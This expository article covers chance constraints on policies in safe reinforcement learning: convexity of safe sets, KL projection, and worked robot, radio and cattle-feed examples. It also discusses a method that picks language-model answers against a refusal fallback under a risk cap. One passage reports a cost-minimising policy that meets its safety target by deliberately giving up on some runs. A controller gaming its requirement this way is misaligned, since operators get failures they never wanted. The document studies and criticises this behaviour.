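# When the set of safe policies is convex: chance constraints on action distributions

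## Safety requirements on policies and what convexity means

A policy assigns a probability distribution over the available actions to each state a decision-maker can be in. A chance constraint on a policy requires a safety condition to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. The policies that meet this requirement form the safe set. The difficulty of finding the best safe policy, or of repairing an unsafe one, depends heavily on the shape of that set. Both tasks are usually easier when the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

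Chance constraints come from the oil business. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating oil production when weather and demand are uncertain. According to Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the client was Standard Oil of New Jersey, and the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game. The modellers dropped it because the "clairvoyant malevolence" of such an opponent did not suit the weather. The company's rule was to supply all demand, but it had already failed to do so several times, so the modellers wanted to write the rule as a constraint that holds almost always. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, then set out the general method for decisions taken in sequence, which is to determine the optimal probability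 distributions first and then look for decision rules of a prescribed form that come close to them.

### Policies as points

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the standard model, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A policy π maps each state s to an action distribution π(·|s). The possible action distributions form the probability simplex, which is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers, one per action, that sum to 1. The simplex is a triangle when there are three actions and a line segment when there are two, in which case a single number specifies the distribution.

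Suppose a warehouse robot can cross a corridor fast or slowly, and let p be the probability that it crosses fast. Fast crossings end in a collision 20% of the time and slow ones 2% of the time. These rates are invented and much too high for a real warehouse. The chance of harm is 0.2p + 0.02(1 − p), or 0.02 + 0.18p. With a limit of δ = 0.05, the action distribution is safe exactly when p ≤ 1/6.

Without a safety requirement, there is no need to randomise between speeds, because some deterministic policy is always optimal in the standard finite-horizon model, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The requirement makes randomising useful. If speed is worth having, the best safe choice is p = 1/6, because always driving fast is unsafe and always driving slowly gives up speed that the requirement permits.

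The inequality p ≤ 1/6 describes a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. In general, a half-space consists of all x with a·x ≤ b, for a fixed vector a and number b. Half-spaces are convex. If a·x ≤ b and a·y ≤ b, then for any weight w between 0 and 1, the average z = wx + (1 − w)y satisfies a·z = w(a·x) + (1 − w)(a·y) ≤ b. The intersection of convex sets is also convex, because if two points belong to every set, so does any weighted average of them.

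A policy for many states is a list of action distributions, one per state, so it is a single point in a larger space. A requirement in one state restricts only that state's part of the list. If every state has a convex requirement, the set of policies that meet all of them is an intersection of convex sets, so it is convex however many states there are.

The safe set may also be empty. Suppose the floor of one corridor is wet, so that driving fast there does harm 30% of the time and driving slowly does harm 6% of the time. Every mixture of the two does harm at least 6% of the time, so no action distribution meets the 5% limit. One such corridor makes the whole safe set empty, even if all the others are harmless. Requirements that are each easy to meet can also conflict within a state. Suppose that in the dry corridor slow crossings are late half the time and fast ones never are, and that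 the operator tolerates lateness in 10% of crossings. This requires p ≥ 0.8, which no p below 1/6 satisfies. The empty set counts as convex, so convexity and non-emptiness need separate checks.

### Where the probability comes from

The phrase "unsafe with probability at most 5%" does not specify what is random. Charnes and colleagues noted that a chance constraint has as many interpretations as the probability operator in it. For policies, four sources of probability matter, and whether the set of safe policies is convex depends on which one the requirement refers to.

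Suppose the site rules forbid fast driving, so that drawing that action is itself the failure. The requirement is then p ≤ 0.05, where p is the probability of driving fast, and the policies that satisfy it form a half-space.

A disturbance can also come after the action, for example when someone may step out of a doorway. Each action then has a known harm rate, and the policy's chance of harm is the average of those rates, weighted by the probability of each action, so the constraint p ≤ 1/6 again defines a half-space.

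In chance-constrained programming, the decision is usually a vector of quantities x, and the feasible set contains every x that satisfies a condition on x and random data, such as these disturbances, with high enough probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, warn that this set can be non-convex even when the condition is affine in both x and the data, although Prékopa's theorem on log-concave distributions guarantees convexity for an important class of problems. *Chance-Constrained Set Multicover Problem* (2024) notes that the set can even consist of separate pieces. This is consistent with the half-space above, because averaging two actions is different from averaging two action distributions. The average of steering left and steering right is driving straight ahead, whereas averaging the two corresponding distributions gives a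 coin toss between left and right.

When the requirement covers a whole run, failure can happen at any step, and earlier actions affect later danger. Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, explicitly assumed that the choice of x does not affect the distribution of the random data. That assumption fails for a robot moving through a building. Leaving aside the collision rates, suppose the robot crosses corridor A and then corridor B, driving fast with probabilities p and q. Its brakes overheat and fail if it drives fast in both, and otherwise nothing goes wrong. The chance of harm is pq, and the requirement is pq ≤ 0.05. The policies "fast in A, slow in B" and "slow in A, fast in B" are both safe, but their average, p = q = 1/2, fails a quarter of the time, so the safe set is not convex.

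Researchers currently use requirements on whole runs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended a training method for robot controllers to handle limits on the probability of leaving a safe region at any time in a run. They tried the method on a humanoid and a small drone. They stress that such a limit is not equivalent to the more common expected-cost constraint, which caps the average total cost of a run.

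*Ignorance of the harm rates.* An operator who doesn't know the harm rates may require confidence that the policy's harm rate stays under a cap. Suppose there is a single corridor and the cap is 5%. The operator gives a 4% probability to a faulty pedestrian sensor, in which case fast driving does harm half the time and slow driving never does. She gives another 4% to a broken forklift alarm, in which case slow driving does harm half the time and fast driving never does. Otherwise both speeds are harmless. Always driving fast breaks the cap only if the sensor is faulty, so she can be 96% confident that it stays under the cap. The same is true of always driving slowly. The 50:50 mixture has a harm rate of 25% under either fault, so she can be only 92% confident in it. If she requires 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), both pure policies pass but their average fails.

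If she had first averaged the harm rates over her uncertainty, every p would have had a 2% chance of harm and been safe. The two calculations use the same robot and the same beliefs, and differ only in the event whose probability she limits.

### Two ways to average policies

The brake example mixed the two policies state by state, averaging their action distributions in each corridor. Another way to mix them is to toss a coin once, at the start, and follow the chosen policy throughout. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses "mixed policy" for a deterministic policy drawn at random before the run begins, and "stochastic policy" for one that draws an action at every step.

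If a coin toss at the start of each run decides which policy to follow, the brakes never fail, because each run is either fast-then-slow or slow-then-fast. More generally, if policies X and Y fail in a run with probabilities x and y, then choosing X with probability w and Y otherwise gives a failure probability of wx + (1 − w)y, which is at most δ if x and y both are. So a limit on the failure probability of a run always defines a convex set when initial coin tosses are allowed. The non-convexity in the brake example comes from mixing the policies state by state.

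The robot must remember the result of the coin toss, or the state must contain equivalent information. A robot that sees only "corridor B" cannot tell which policy it is following. If the state records whether the brakes are hot, the robot can toss a coin in A and then drive slowly in B when they are hot and fast when they are cool. Schmid and colleagues similarly add to the state a binary variable that records whether the run has been safe so far. They show that an optimal policy can then be a random choice between two deterministic ones. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming (2024)* applies the same arithmetic in practice. When the candidate policy that performs better on the objective is not safe enough, it mixes the two candidates so that the safety probability exactly equals the required level.

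An initial coin toss does not help when the harm rates are unknown, at least if the cap applies to the harm rate with the toss included. In a single corridor, the two ways of averaging are equivalent, and the 50:50 policy still has a 25% harm rate under either fault.

A more practical worry about coin tosses is that a policy can meet its safety limit on average by deliberately failing some of the time. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions, one that costs nothing and always fails, and another that costs 1 and is safe half the time. If the required safety is 25%, the unique lowest-cost policy is to toss a fair coin between them, so the system chooses certain failure in half of all runs. In the paper's simulation of a delivery robot, the standard method also met a 60% success requirement partly by "giving up"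 on some deliveries. The paper's remedy is to count only the cost of safe runs in the objective. Convexity of the safe set does not prevent this behaviour, and if anything makes such policies easier to compute.

### Each state, all states together, or the average state

A safety requirement must also specify whether it applies to each state separately or to the whole run. In the collision example, suppose the robot crosses two dry corridors, A and B, where collisions are independent. If the chance of harm is limited to 5% in each corridor, p and q can both be 1/6. A joint chance constraint instead requires a probability of at least 95% that both crossings are free of harm. The policy with p = q = 1/6 fails this constraint because that probability is only 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Hillier thought the joint form might suit constraints whose failures are strongly dependent, but called it less tractable.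 Schmid and colleagues find it generally more meaningful than a limit at each step when runs have limited length. It is of little use over an endless run because, under mild assumptions, the probability of never failing is zero.

A limit on the average chance of harm across states is weaker than the same limit in each state. If the two corridors count equally, a policy with an 8% chance of harm in A (p = 1/3) and 2% in B (q = 0) meets a 5% limit on the average, even though it exceeds 5% in A. When the weights are fixed, the average is linear in the policy, so the safe set is convex. But the policy often affects how often the robot enters each corridor, which changes the weights, and the average over a run is then typically not linear in the policy. Researchers recover linearity by working with occupancy measures, which count expected visits to each state-action pair, as *Provably Learning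 Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) does.

### What convexity makes possible

Convexity means that averages of safe policies are safe. Its most direct benefit is that a designer can blend two safe policies state by state without a new safety check.

If the objective being maximised is concave, convexity also ensures that every local optimum is global. The straight line from any safe policy to a better one stays inside the safe set, and the objective improves as soon as the policy moves along it. Without convexity, a learner can get stuck. Suppose the robot with the fragile brakes gets a reward of 1 for driving fast in A and 1.2 for driving fast in B. At p = 1, q = 0.05 it earns 1.06, and every small safe change lowers its reward, even though the safe policy p = 0.05, q = 1 earns 1.25.

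Convexity also makes projections unique. Many learning methods take a step that may leave the safe set and then move to the nearest safe point. If the set is non-empty, closed and convex, there is exactly one nearest point, because if two points tied, their midpoint would be nearer. The safe set for the fragile brakes is not convex, and the unsafe policy "always fast" has two nearest safe policies, roughly (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95).

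Convexity's remaining benefit is for methods that penalise violations instead of forbidding them. Such a method subtracts λ from the objective for each unit by which a policy exceeds the limit (and adds λ for each unit below it), finds the best policy for that λ, and chooses the λ that gives the tightest bound on what a safe policy can achieve. The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the true constrained optimum. For a concave objective and convex constraints, the gap is zero if Slater's condition holds, that is, if some policy meets the inequality constraints with room to spare (linear constraints do not need the room). In the original corridor, slow driving has a 2% chance of harm against a limit of 5%, so the condition holds. Let the reward be p. When λ is 1/0.18, about 5.6, both speeds give the same penalised reward and the bound is 1/6, which equals the best safe p.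 If randomising is forbidden, p must be 0 or 1. The best safe reward then drops to 0 while the bound stays at 1/6, so the duality gap is 1/6.

All of these guarantees except the safety of averages need a well-behaved objective or distance as well as a convex safe set. In a single state, expected reward is linear in the action distribution, so the objective meets this requirement. Over a run, it may not. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) observes that even a cost that is convex in the occupancy measure is generally not convex in the policy. A learner can therefore still face local optima on a convex safe set if the reward is not concave in the policy.

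## A cap on the chance of harm in each state

The corridor limit p ≤ 1/6 is the two-action case of a requirement that works for any number of actions and states. Suppose each action a in state s has a known probability of harm h(s,a). The operator requires, in every state s, that

Σ_a π(a|s) h(s,a) ≤ δ.

The sum is linear in the action distribution, so the distributions that meet the requirement form the intersection of the probability simplex with a half-space. This intersection is a polytope, a bounded region with finitely many flat faces. A policy is safe exactly when its action distribution in each state lies in that state's polytope. The set of safe policies is therefore the product of these polytopes, and it is convex because each polytope is convex.

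The safe set is non-empty exactly when every state has at least one action with h(s,a) ≤ δ. If every state has such an action, a policy that always takes one is safe. If some state has none, as in the wet corridor, every mixture of its actions has a harm rate above δ. The test compares δ with the harm rate of the least harmful action, once per state.

### Other convex requirements

A nonlinear requirement also gives a convex set if it has the form g ≤ c, where g is a convex function of the action distribution. If x and y both meet the requirement and 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, then g(wx + (1 − w)y) ≤ wg(x) + (1 − w)g(y) ≤ c, so their weighted average meets it too.

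The direction of an entropy constraint can determine whether the safe set is convex. The entropy of an action distribution p, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), is a concave function that is 0 when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. A security patrol that must stay hard to predict needs a lower bound, H(p) ≥ c. This is the same as −H(p) ≤ −c, with a convex function on the left, so the safe set is convex. A robot whose human co-workers need to anticipate its moves might instead have an upper bound. With two actions, an upper bound of 0.5 allows choosing either action with certainty (entropy 0) but excludes the even mixture of the two (entropy log 2, about 0.69), so the safe set is not convex.

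The simple test for non-emptiness does not work for these requirements. For example, no single action meets a positive lower bound on entropy, although a mixture can. In general, one has to minimise g over the whole simplex and compare the minimum with c.

### An example with three speeds

Suppose the warehouse robot has three speeds in some corridor. Slow driving does harm with probability 0.01, medium with 0.05 and fast with 0.20, and the cap is 0.08. Always driving slowly and always driving at medium speed are both safe, so they are two corners of the polytope. The other two corners lie on the edges of the simplex that join a safe speed to the unsafe one, at the points where the probability of harm equals the cap. If the robot drives fast with probability q and slowly otherwise, the probability of harm is 0.01 + 0.19q, which reaches 0.08 at q = 7/19, or about 0.368. If it drives fast with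 probability q and at medium speed otherwise, the probability of harm is 0.05 + 0.15q, which reaches 0.08 at q = 0.2. The four corners, written as probabilities of slow, medium and fast driving, are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.632, 0, 0.368) and (0, 0.8, 0.2).

Each corner mixes at most two speeds. The same limit holds for any number of actions, because a single flat boundary can create new corners only on the edges of the simplex. When the reward in a state is linear in the action distribution, it reaches its maximum at some corner, so some best safe choice there mixes at most two actions.

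### Projecting an unsafe policy

A robot that picks its speed uniformly at random has a harm rate of 0.26/3, or about 0.087, which is slightly too high. To repair it, a designer can look for the safe distribution that differs least from the uniform one. A common measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The KL projection of q is the safe p that minimises it. Assume that q gives every action some probability and breaks the cap, and that at least one action has harm below δ.

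Attach a multiplier λ to the harm cap and a multiplier ν to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

log(p(a)/q(a)) + 1 + λh(a) + ν = 0,

and solving for p(a) gives

p_λ(a) = q(a) e^(−λh(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b q(b) e^(−λh(b)).

The projection shrinks each action's probability by a factor that depends on its harm, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The derivative of the harm rate of p_λ with respect to λ is minus the variance of h under p_λ, so the harm rate keeps falling as λ grows. It starts at the harm rate of q and approaches that of the least harmful action. Exactly one λ makes it equal to δ, and a computer can find that λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

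For the robot, λ is about 1.02 and the projected distribution is (0.359, 0.345, 0.296). The probability of fast driving falls from 0.333 to 0.296, and the probabilities of the other two speeds rise.

Substituting the exponential formula into the definition of the divergence shows that no other safe distribution is as close. For every p,

D(p‖q) = D(p‖p_λ) + D(p_λ‖q) + λ(δ − Σ_a p(a)h(a)).

If p is safe, the last term is at least zero. The term D(p‖p_λ) is positive unless p = p_λ. So p_λ is closer to q than any other safe distribution is.

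When q is uniform over K actions, D(p‖q) equals log K − H(p), so the projection is also the safe distribution with the highest entropy. Here that entropy is about 1.095, while the uniform distribution has entropy log 3, or about 1.099. If the operator also required an entropy of at least 1.097, no action distribution would meet both that requirement and the cap on the chance of harm.

### A radio that hops between channels

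*Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) uses this projection in a simulated radio. The transmitter picks one of 12 channels in each of 10,000 time slots, while a jammer attacks one channel per slot. A public predictor gives the probability h(k) that the jammer will attack channel k. The jammer commits to its target before the transmitter forms its policy, and the transmitter does not see the target. The two choices are therefore independent given the public information, so the chance of a hit is exactly Σ p(k)h(k).

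The transmitter combines two learning methods, one that pools experience across all conditions and one that learns separately for different conditions. It adds some exploration and then projects the combined policy onto the set of policies that satisfy the cap. The projection comes last because exploration added afterwards could break the cap. If no channel is safe enough, the transmitter uses only the least risky channels and records a violation.

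With one attack per slot, the 12 attack probabilities sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/12, or about 0.083. The caps in the paper's main calibration range from 0.085 to 0.14, so the safe set there is never empty. It always contains the uniform policy, whose hit probability is exactly 1/12.

Against the jammer that exposed the learned policies most, the version that weighs risk but does not project delivered 3.236 megabits per second and was hit in 13.4% of slots. Projection onto a cap of 0.11 reduced the hits to 10.8% and kept 95.9% of the throughput, partly because Chen and Zhou had used separate calibration runs to choose the safest cap that kept at least 95%. In those runs, tightening the cap from 0.14 to 0.085 reduced throughput from 3.214 to 2.662 megabits per second and increased the share of slots in which projection changed the policy from 32% to nearly all.

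The cap made no difference against a jammer that attacked at random, because every channel was equally risky and every policy had a 1/12 chance of being hit. Against a jammer that swept through the channels in order, projection cut hits from 8.4% to 4.8% and raised throughput from 3.568 to 3.697. Throughput presumably rose because a jammed channel carries less data.

Chen and Zhou also show that if a quantity varies by at most G between actions, a projection changes its expected value by at most G√(D/2), where D is the divergence between the old and new policies. For the robot with three speeds, D is about 0.0034, so the expected value of a reward that ranges from 0 to 1 can change by at most 0.041. All of these results assume that the attack probabilities are correct and that the jammer cannot react to the current policy. An error of up to ε in each attack probability can add up to ε to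 the chance of a hit. The radio has been tested only in simulation.

### A fallback that is always safe

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) applies a linear cap to a language model's answers. For each prompt, the system takes a finite set of candidate answers and adds a fallback, typically a refusal. It scores every candidate for helpfulness and risk, in the basic version by asking the model itself yes-or-no questions about each answer. It then subtracts the fallback's scores to get candidate i's gain in helpfulness, M_i, and extra risk, Δ_i. A linear program chooses the probabilities π_i that maximise Σ π_i M_i subject to the cap Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T, and the system draws its answer with those probabilities.

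The fallback has M = 0 and Δ = 0 by construction. If T is at least 0, giving the fallback all the probability meets the cap. The safe set is then never empty, and the best safe mixture scores at least as well on helpfulness as the fallback. A robot that can always stop safely has the same guarantee. If T is negative, the safe set can be empty, because a safe mixture must be less risky than the fallback. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh use T = −2 in their comparison with simpler selection rules. Their system still returns the fallback when the program has no solution, even though the fallback does not meet that cap.

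Their cap also has the same geometry as a chance constraint, but it limits the average risk score, and the scores are logarithms of probabilities. Suppose two answers have a 90% and a 0.1% chance of harm. An even mixture is harmful about 45% of the time, yet its average log score equals that of a single answer with about a 3% chance of harm. A cap on the average log score can therefore accept mixtures that a cap on the probability would reject.

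Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested the method on five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. It came first or tied for first in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although they report that 11 of those results used a smooth penalty instead of the hard cap. They tested the hard cap on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 candidate responses that people have labelled as complying or refusing. With LLaMA-2-7B as the scorer, the expected rate of compliance was 5.1%, compared with 27.2% for the best competing rule. With the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, it was 41.5%, worse than every competing rule. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to poorly calibrated scores, which is plausible because the linear program has no other information about risk.

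A further experiment compared the linear program with a rule that discards every candidate above a risk threshold and picks the most helpful of the rest. Both used the same scores from a separate safety classifier. With T = −2, the linear program selected a safe response to 419 of the 440 requests. For the strictest threshold, the paper reports 338 in its text and 392 in its table, so the claimed lead of 81 may be only 27. In the table, that threshold also has a lower expected compliance rate than the linear program, 10.9% against 15.5%. The linear program's advantage is clearer at T = −5, where it selected a safe response to 436 requests and had an expected compliance rate of 1.1%, both better than the results for any threshold.

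### Optima on the boundary

If every distribution that maximises the objective breaks the cap, the best safe distribution has a chance of harm exactly equal to the cap, which leaves no margin for error. If its chance of harm were lower, a small step towards an unconstrained optimum would remain safe and improve the objective.

Suppose the robot with three speeds earns rewards of 0, 1 and r for slow, medium and fast driving. The two corners on the boundary earn 7r/19 and 0.8 + 0.2r, which are equal at r = 4.75. At r = 4.7, the best safe choice is medium speed 80% of the time and fast 20%. At r = 4.8, it is slow 63% of the time and fast 37%. Choosing the wrong corner at either value lowers the reward by less than 0.01, but the robot behaves very differently. Errors in the harm rates are more serious. If fast driving actually causes harm 22% of the time, the two corners have harm rates of 8.7%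 and 8.4%, and both break the 8% cap.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove general versions of both effects. Their smooth penalty, which begins to rise before the cap, avoids some of the sudden switching but allows small violations. A KL projection doesn't jump between corners, because its exponential formula changes gradually with the harm rates. But whenever the projection changes the policy, the new policy lies on the boundary, so it is just as exposed to underestimated harm.

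The guarantee can also fail because a mixture meets the cap only if the system samples from it. For reproducible deployments, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest fixing the random seed or always returning the most probable answer. If the robot's cap is raised to 0.15, a mixture of 26% slow and 74% fast driving just meets it. But a robot that always takes the more probable speed will always drive fast, with a harm rate of 0.20.

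Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, choose a cap that suits such a robot. They label each action safe or unsafe and assume that every state has a safe action. They require the safe actions to have a total probability above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any state that also has an unsafe one. If M is 3, the total must be above 3/4. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. The guarantee holds only if the robot always takes the most probable action, since sampling could still pick an unsafe one almost a quarter of the time.

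Their requirement is linear in the action distribution, but they train a neural network, and the set of safe network parameters need not be convex because averaging parameters does not generally average the distributions they produce. Suppose a policy gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the action's score. Two safe actions have adjustable scores, and an unsafe one has a fixed score of 0 and a probability capped at 10%. The safe actions' scores can be (2.2, −10) or (−10, 2.2), and both meet the cap. The average of these scores, (−3.9, −3.9), gives the unsafe action a probability of 96%.

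Anisimov and colleagues therefore compute a box of parameters around a safe policy, in which every policy provably meets the requirement, and move the parameters back into the box after each training step. The box is a convex inner approximation of the safe parameters. They tested the method in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, by retraining a safe policy on a new arrangement of holes. After unrestricted retraining, 10% of runs on the original grid were safe. With the box, all runs on the original grid were safe, and the policy did as well on the new grid as it did without the box. On larger grids of up to 8 × 8 squares, the policy stayed safe on the original task but did slightly worse on the new one.

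### States that a policy cannot tell apart

The product structure requires the policy to know which state it is in. Suppose the policy can't distinguish between two states, so it must use the same action distribution in both. There are two actions. The first never causes harm in state 1 and always causes harm in state 2, and the second does the reverse. If δ = 0.1 and the policy takes the first action with probability p, state 1 requires p ≥ 0.9 and state 2 requires p ≤ 0.1. No distribution is safe in both states, even though each state has a harmless action.

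The shared distribution must lie in the intersection of the two polytopes. That intersection is convex, but checking the least harmful action in each state no longer shows whether it is empty. A linear program can test this by finding the distribution that minimizes the highest harm rate across the indistinguishable states. In the example, that distribution has p = 1/2 and a harm rate of 0.5 in both states. If δ were exactly 0.5, it would be the only safe choice, and neither action would be safe by itself.

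The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games implies that no shared safe distribution exists exactly when some weights on the states, summing to 1, give every action an average harm above δ. Here, equal weights give both actions an average harm of 0.5, so no shared safe distribution exists.

Better sensors would solve the problem by letting the policy treat the states differently. A fallback action that is harmless in both states would also solve it, but the policy would have to use it often. With δ = 0.1, each of the original actions can have a probability of at most 0.1, so the policy must choose the fallback at least 80% of the time. A language model is in a similar position when the same prompt could come from a harmless user or a malicious one. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh use this uncertainty to motivate their method.

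### Making a multi-step requirement linear

An action's harm may include later harm, which usually depends on the rest of the policy. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the requirement linear by fixing the later choices in advance. They want to estimate the average reward of a target policy π from as few runs as possible. Running π itself can give noisy estimates, so they collect data with another policy μ and weight each reward by the ratio π/μ. To limit the danger, they require μ's expected cost to be at most 1 + ε times that of π, for some ε ≥ 0. In the one-step case, this expected-cost constraint caps the chance of harm if harm has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0.

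With a single step, the part of the estimate's variance that depends on μ is Σ π(a)²r(a)²/μ(a). Each term is convex in μ(a), and the cost constraint is linear, so the problem is convex. It always has a solution because μ = π meets the cap. Chen and colleagues point out that with a fixed absolute cap, the problem may have no solution.

Suppose π chooses evenly between two actions with costs 0 and 1. If their rewards are 3 and 1, the best μ takes the zero-cost action 75% of the time, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0 and the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.25. If the rewards are swapped, removing the variance would require taking the action with cost 1 75% of the time. This isn't allowed when ε = 0, so the best safe policy is π itself. When ε = 0.2, μ can take that action 60% of the time, which reduces the variance to 0.375.

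For longer runs, the method starts at the last step and works backwards. When it reaches step t, it has already chosen μ for every later step, so the expected cost of each action from step t onwards is a fixed number and the requirement at step t is linear in μ's action distribution there. The action distribution of the target policy π always meets this requirement, because later costs are already at most 1 + ε times what they would be under π, and the immediate cost of following π at step t is at most 1 + ε times itself. The argument works only if costs are never negative.

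Solving the steps backward makes each step's problem convex but not the set of safe multi-step policies, because the cost values depend on later choices. This method also imposes a limit in every state at every step, which is stricter than a single limit on the whole run.

The method still reduced cost substantially under the stricter limit. In simulated grids with 1,000 and 27,000 states, with ε = 0, its average cost per run was about 15% below the target policy's. An earlier method, which minimises variance without a safety limit, had an average cost about 60% above the target policy's. The earlier method matched the accuracy that the target policy achieved at a total cost of 1,000 at a cost of 880, and the safe method matched it at 425. In five simulated robot-control tasks, the safe method reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy by 25% to 58%.

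## Harm rates that are only estimated

The caps in the previous section used known harm rates. An operator who only has estimates from tests can instead require the mixture's average harm to stay under the cap with probability at least 1 − δ, as in the example of the faulty sensor and the broken alarm. Makers of animal feed face the same kind of constraint because the quality of their ingredients varies.

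### Cattle feed with uncertain protein

The classic example comes from van de Panne and Popp (1963), in *Minimum-Cost Cattle Feed Under Probabilistic Protein Constraints*. They looked for the cheapest mix of four ingredients that has at least 5% fat and, with 95% probability, at least 21% protein. Bracken and McCormick (1968), in *Selected Applications of Nonlinear Programming*, give the data and the solution. The ingredients' protein contents are constant within a batch and vary between batches according to independent normal distributions.

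| Ingredient | Guilders per ton | Fat (%) | Mean protein (%) | Variance of protein | Share if protein never varied | Share for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 24.55 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.28 | 68.5% | 63.6% |
| Oats | 26.75 | 5.6 | 11.9 | 0.19 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Sesame flakes | 39.00 | 11.1 | 41.8 | 20.5 | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Groundnut meal | 40.50 | 1.3 | 52.1 | 0.62 | 0% | 5.2% |

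If protein never varied, the cheapest mix would cost 28.94 guilders per ton. Its mean protein content is exactly 21%, so with real ingredients about half of all batches would fall short. The mix that meets the 95% requirement costs 29.89 guilders, about 3% more, and averages 23.4% protein. Nearly all of its variation comes from the sesame flakes. Groundnut meal has more protein and varies much less, but it contains too little fat to replace the flakes.

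The problem became a standard test for optimisation software. It is number 73 in Hock and Schittkowski's collection, and TU Darmstadt's *Nonlinear programming test cases* gives the minimum cost as 29.894378. GAMS's *Chance Constrained Feed Mix Problem* is a runnable version.

### When a policy resembles a feed mix

A feed mill blends its ingredients, so the whole batch has the average protein content, whereas a policy draws one action at a time and its average harm rate appears only over many draws. The feed mix is a fair model of a policy if the harm rates stay the same over those draws, as protein does within a batch, and the operator wants to limit the share of draws that end in harm.

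If the harm rates instead change at random before every draw, the variation averages out, and the policy's long-run harm rate is the average of the mean rates. The requirement is then the linear cap from the previous section. The model also fails if the robot draws an action once and repeats it forever, like a mill that tosses a coin and fills the whole batch with either barley or groundnut meal. The model further assumes that the choice of mixture does not affect the harm rates, but it might if pedestrians grow careless around a robot that usually drives slowly.

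### The normal case

Suppose the vector h of uncertain harm rates in one state has a joint normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. For an action distribution π, the average harm π·h is a weighted sum of these rates, so it is also normal, with mean μ·π and standard deviation s(π) = √(πᵀΣπ). If the rates are independent, s(π)² is the sum of π(a)²σ(a)² over the actions, where σ(a) is the standard deviation of action a's harm rate.

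Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

P(π·h ≤ c) = Φ((c − μ·π)/s(π)),

where c is the cap and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Let z be the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. The requirement P(π·h ≤ c) ≥ 1 − δ holds exactly when (c − μ·π)/s(π) ≥ z, which rearranges to

μ·π + z s(π) ≤ c.

The mean harm plus z standard deviations must not exceed the cap. Bracken and McCormick derive the corresponding condition for protein, which has a floor instead of a cap, so the mean minus z standard deviations must not fall below it.

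To prove convexity, note that s(π) is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)π. By the triangle inequality, any two action distributions x and y and any weight w between 0 and 1 satisfy

s(wx + (1 − w)y) ≤ w s(x) + (1 − w) s(y).

So s is a convex function. If δ ≤ 1/2, then z ≥ 0, and μ·π + z s(π) is the sum of a linear function and a convex one. It is therefore convex, and so is the set where it is at most c. A constraint that bounds a length by a linear function is a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle efficiently. If each state has its own requirement of this kind, the set of safe policies is again a product of convex sets. (A single probability that covers several states at once is harder.)

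At δ = 1/2, z is 0 and the requirement becomes a linear cap on the mean rates. When δ is above 1/2, z is negative, and multiplying the triangle inequality by z reverses it. The left-hand side of the constraint is then concave, so an average of two safe distributions can exceed the cap. The safe set may still be convex. For example, if no mean rate is above the cap, every distribution is safe.

If δ ≤ 1/2 and Σ is invertible, μ·π + z s(π) is the largest value of π·k over all harm vectors k in the ellipsoid (k − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(k − μ) ≤ z². A distribution is therefore safe exactly when it meets the ordinary linear cap for every harm vector in the ellipsoid. The safe set is again an intersection of half-spaces with the simplex, which is another way to see that it is convex. More generally, any convex inner approximation of a linear chance constraint that meets a few regularity conditions is equivalent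 to requiring the constraint to hold for every value of the data in some convex set (Nemirovski, 2012, *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*).

### Two actions, two limits

Suppose two actions have independent harm rates, each with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.03. Let p be the probability of the first action. The mean harm is 0.05 for every p, but the standard deviation is 0.03√(p² + (1 − p)²), which falls from 0.03 for either action alone to about 0.0212 for the even mixture.

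With δ = 0.05, z is about 1.645. Either action alone gives 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.03, or about 0.099, which exceeds the cap of 0.09. The even mixture gives about 0.085, which is safe. The safe set is the interval from p = 0.22 to p = 0.78.

With δ = 0.95 and a cap of 0.01, z is about −1.645. Either action alone is safe at about 0.001, but the even mixture exceeds the cap at about 0.015. The safe set is now two pieces, p ≤ 0.22 and p ≥ 0.78.

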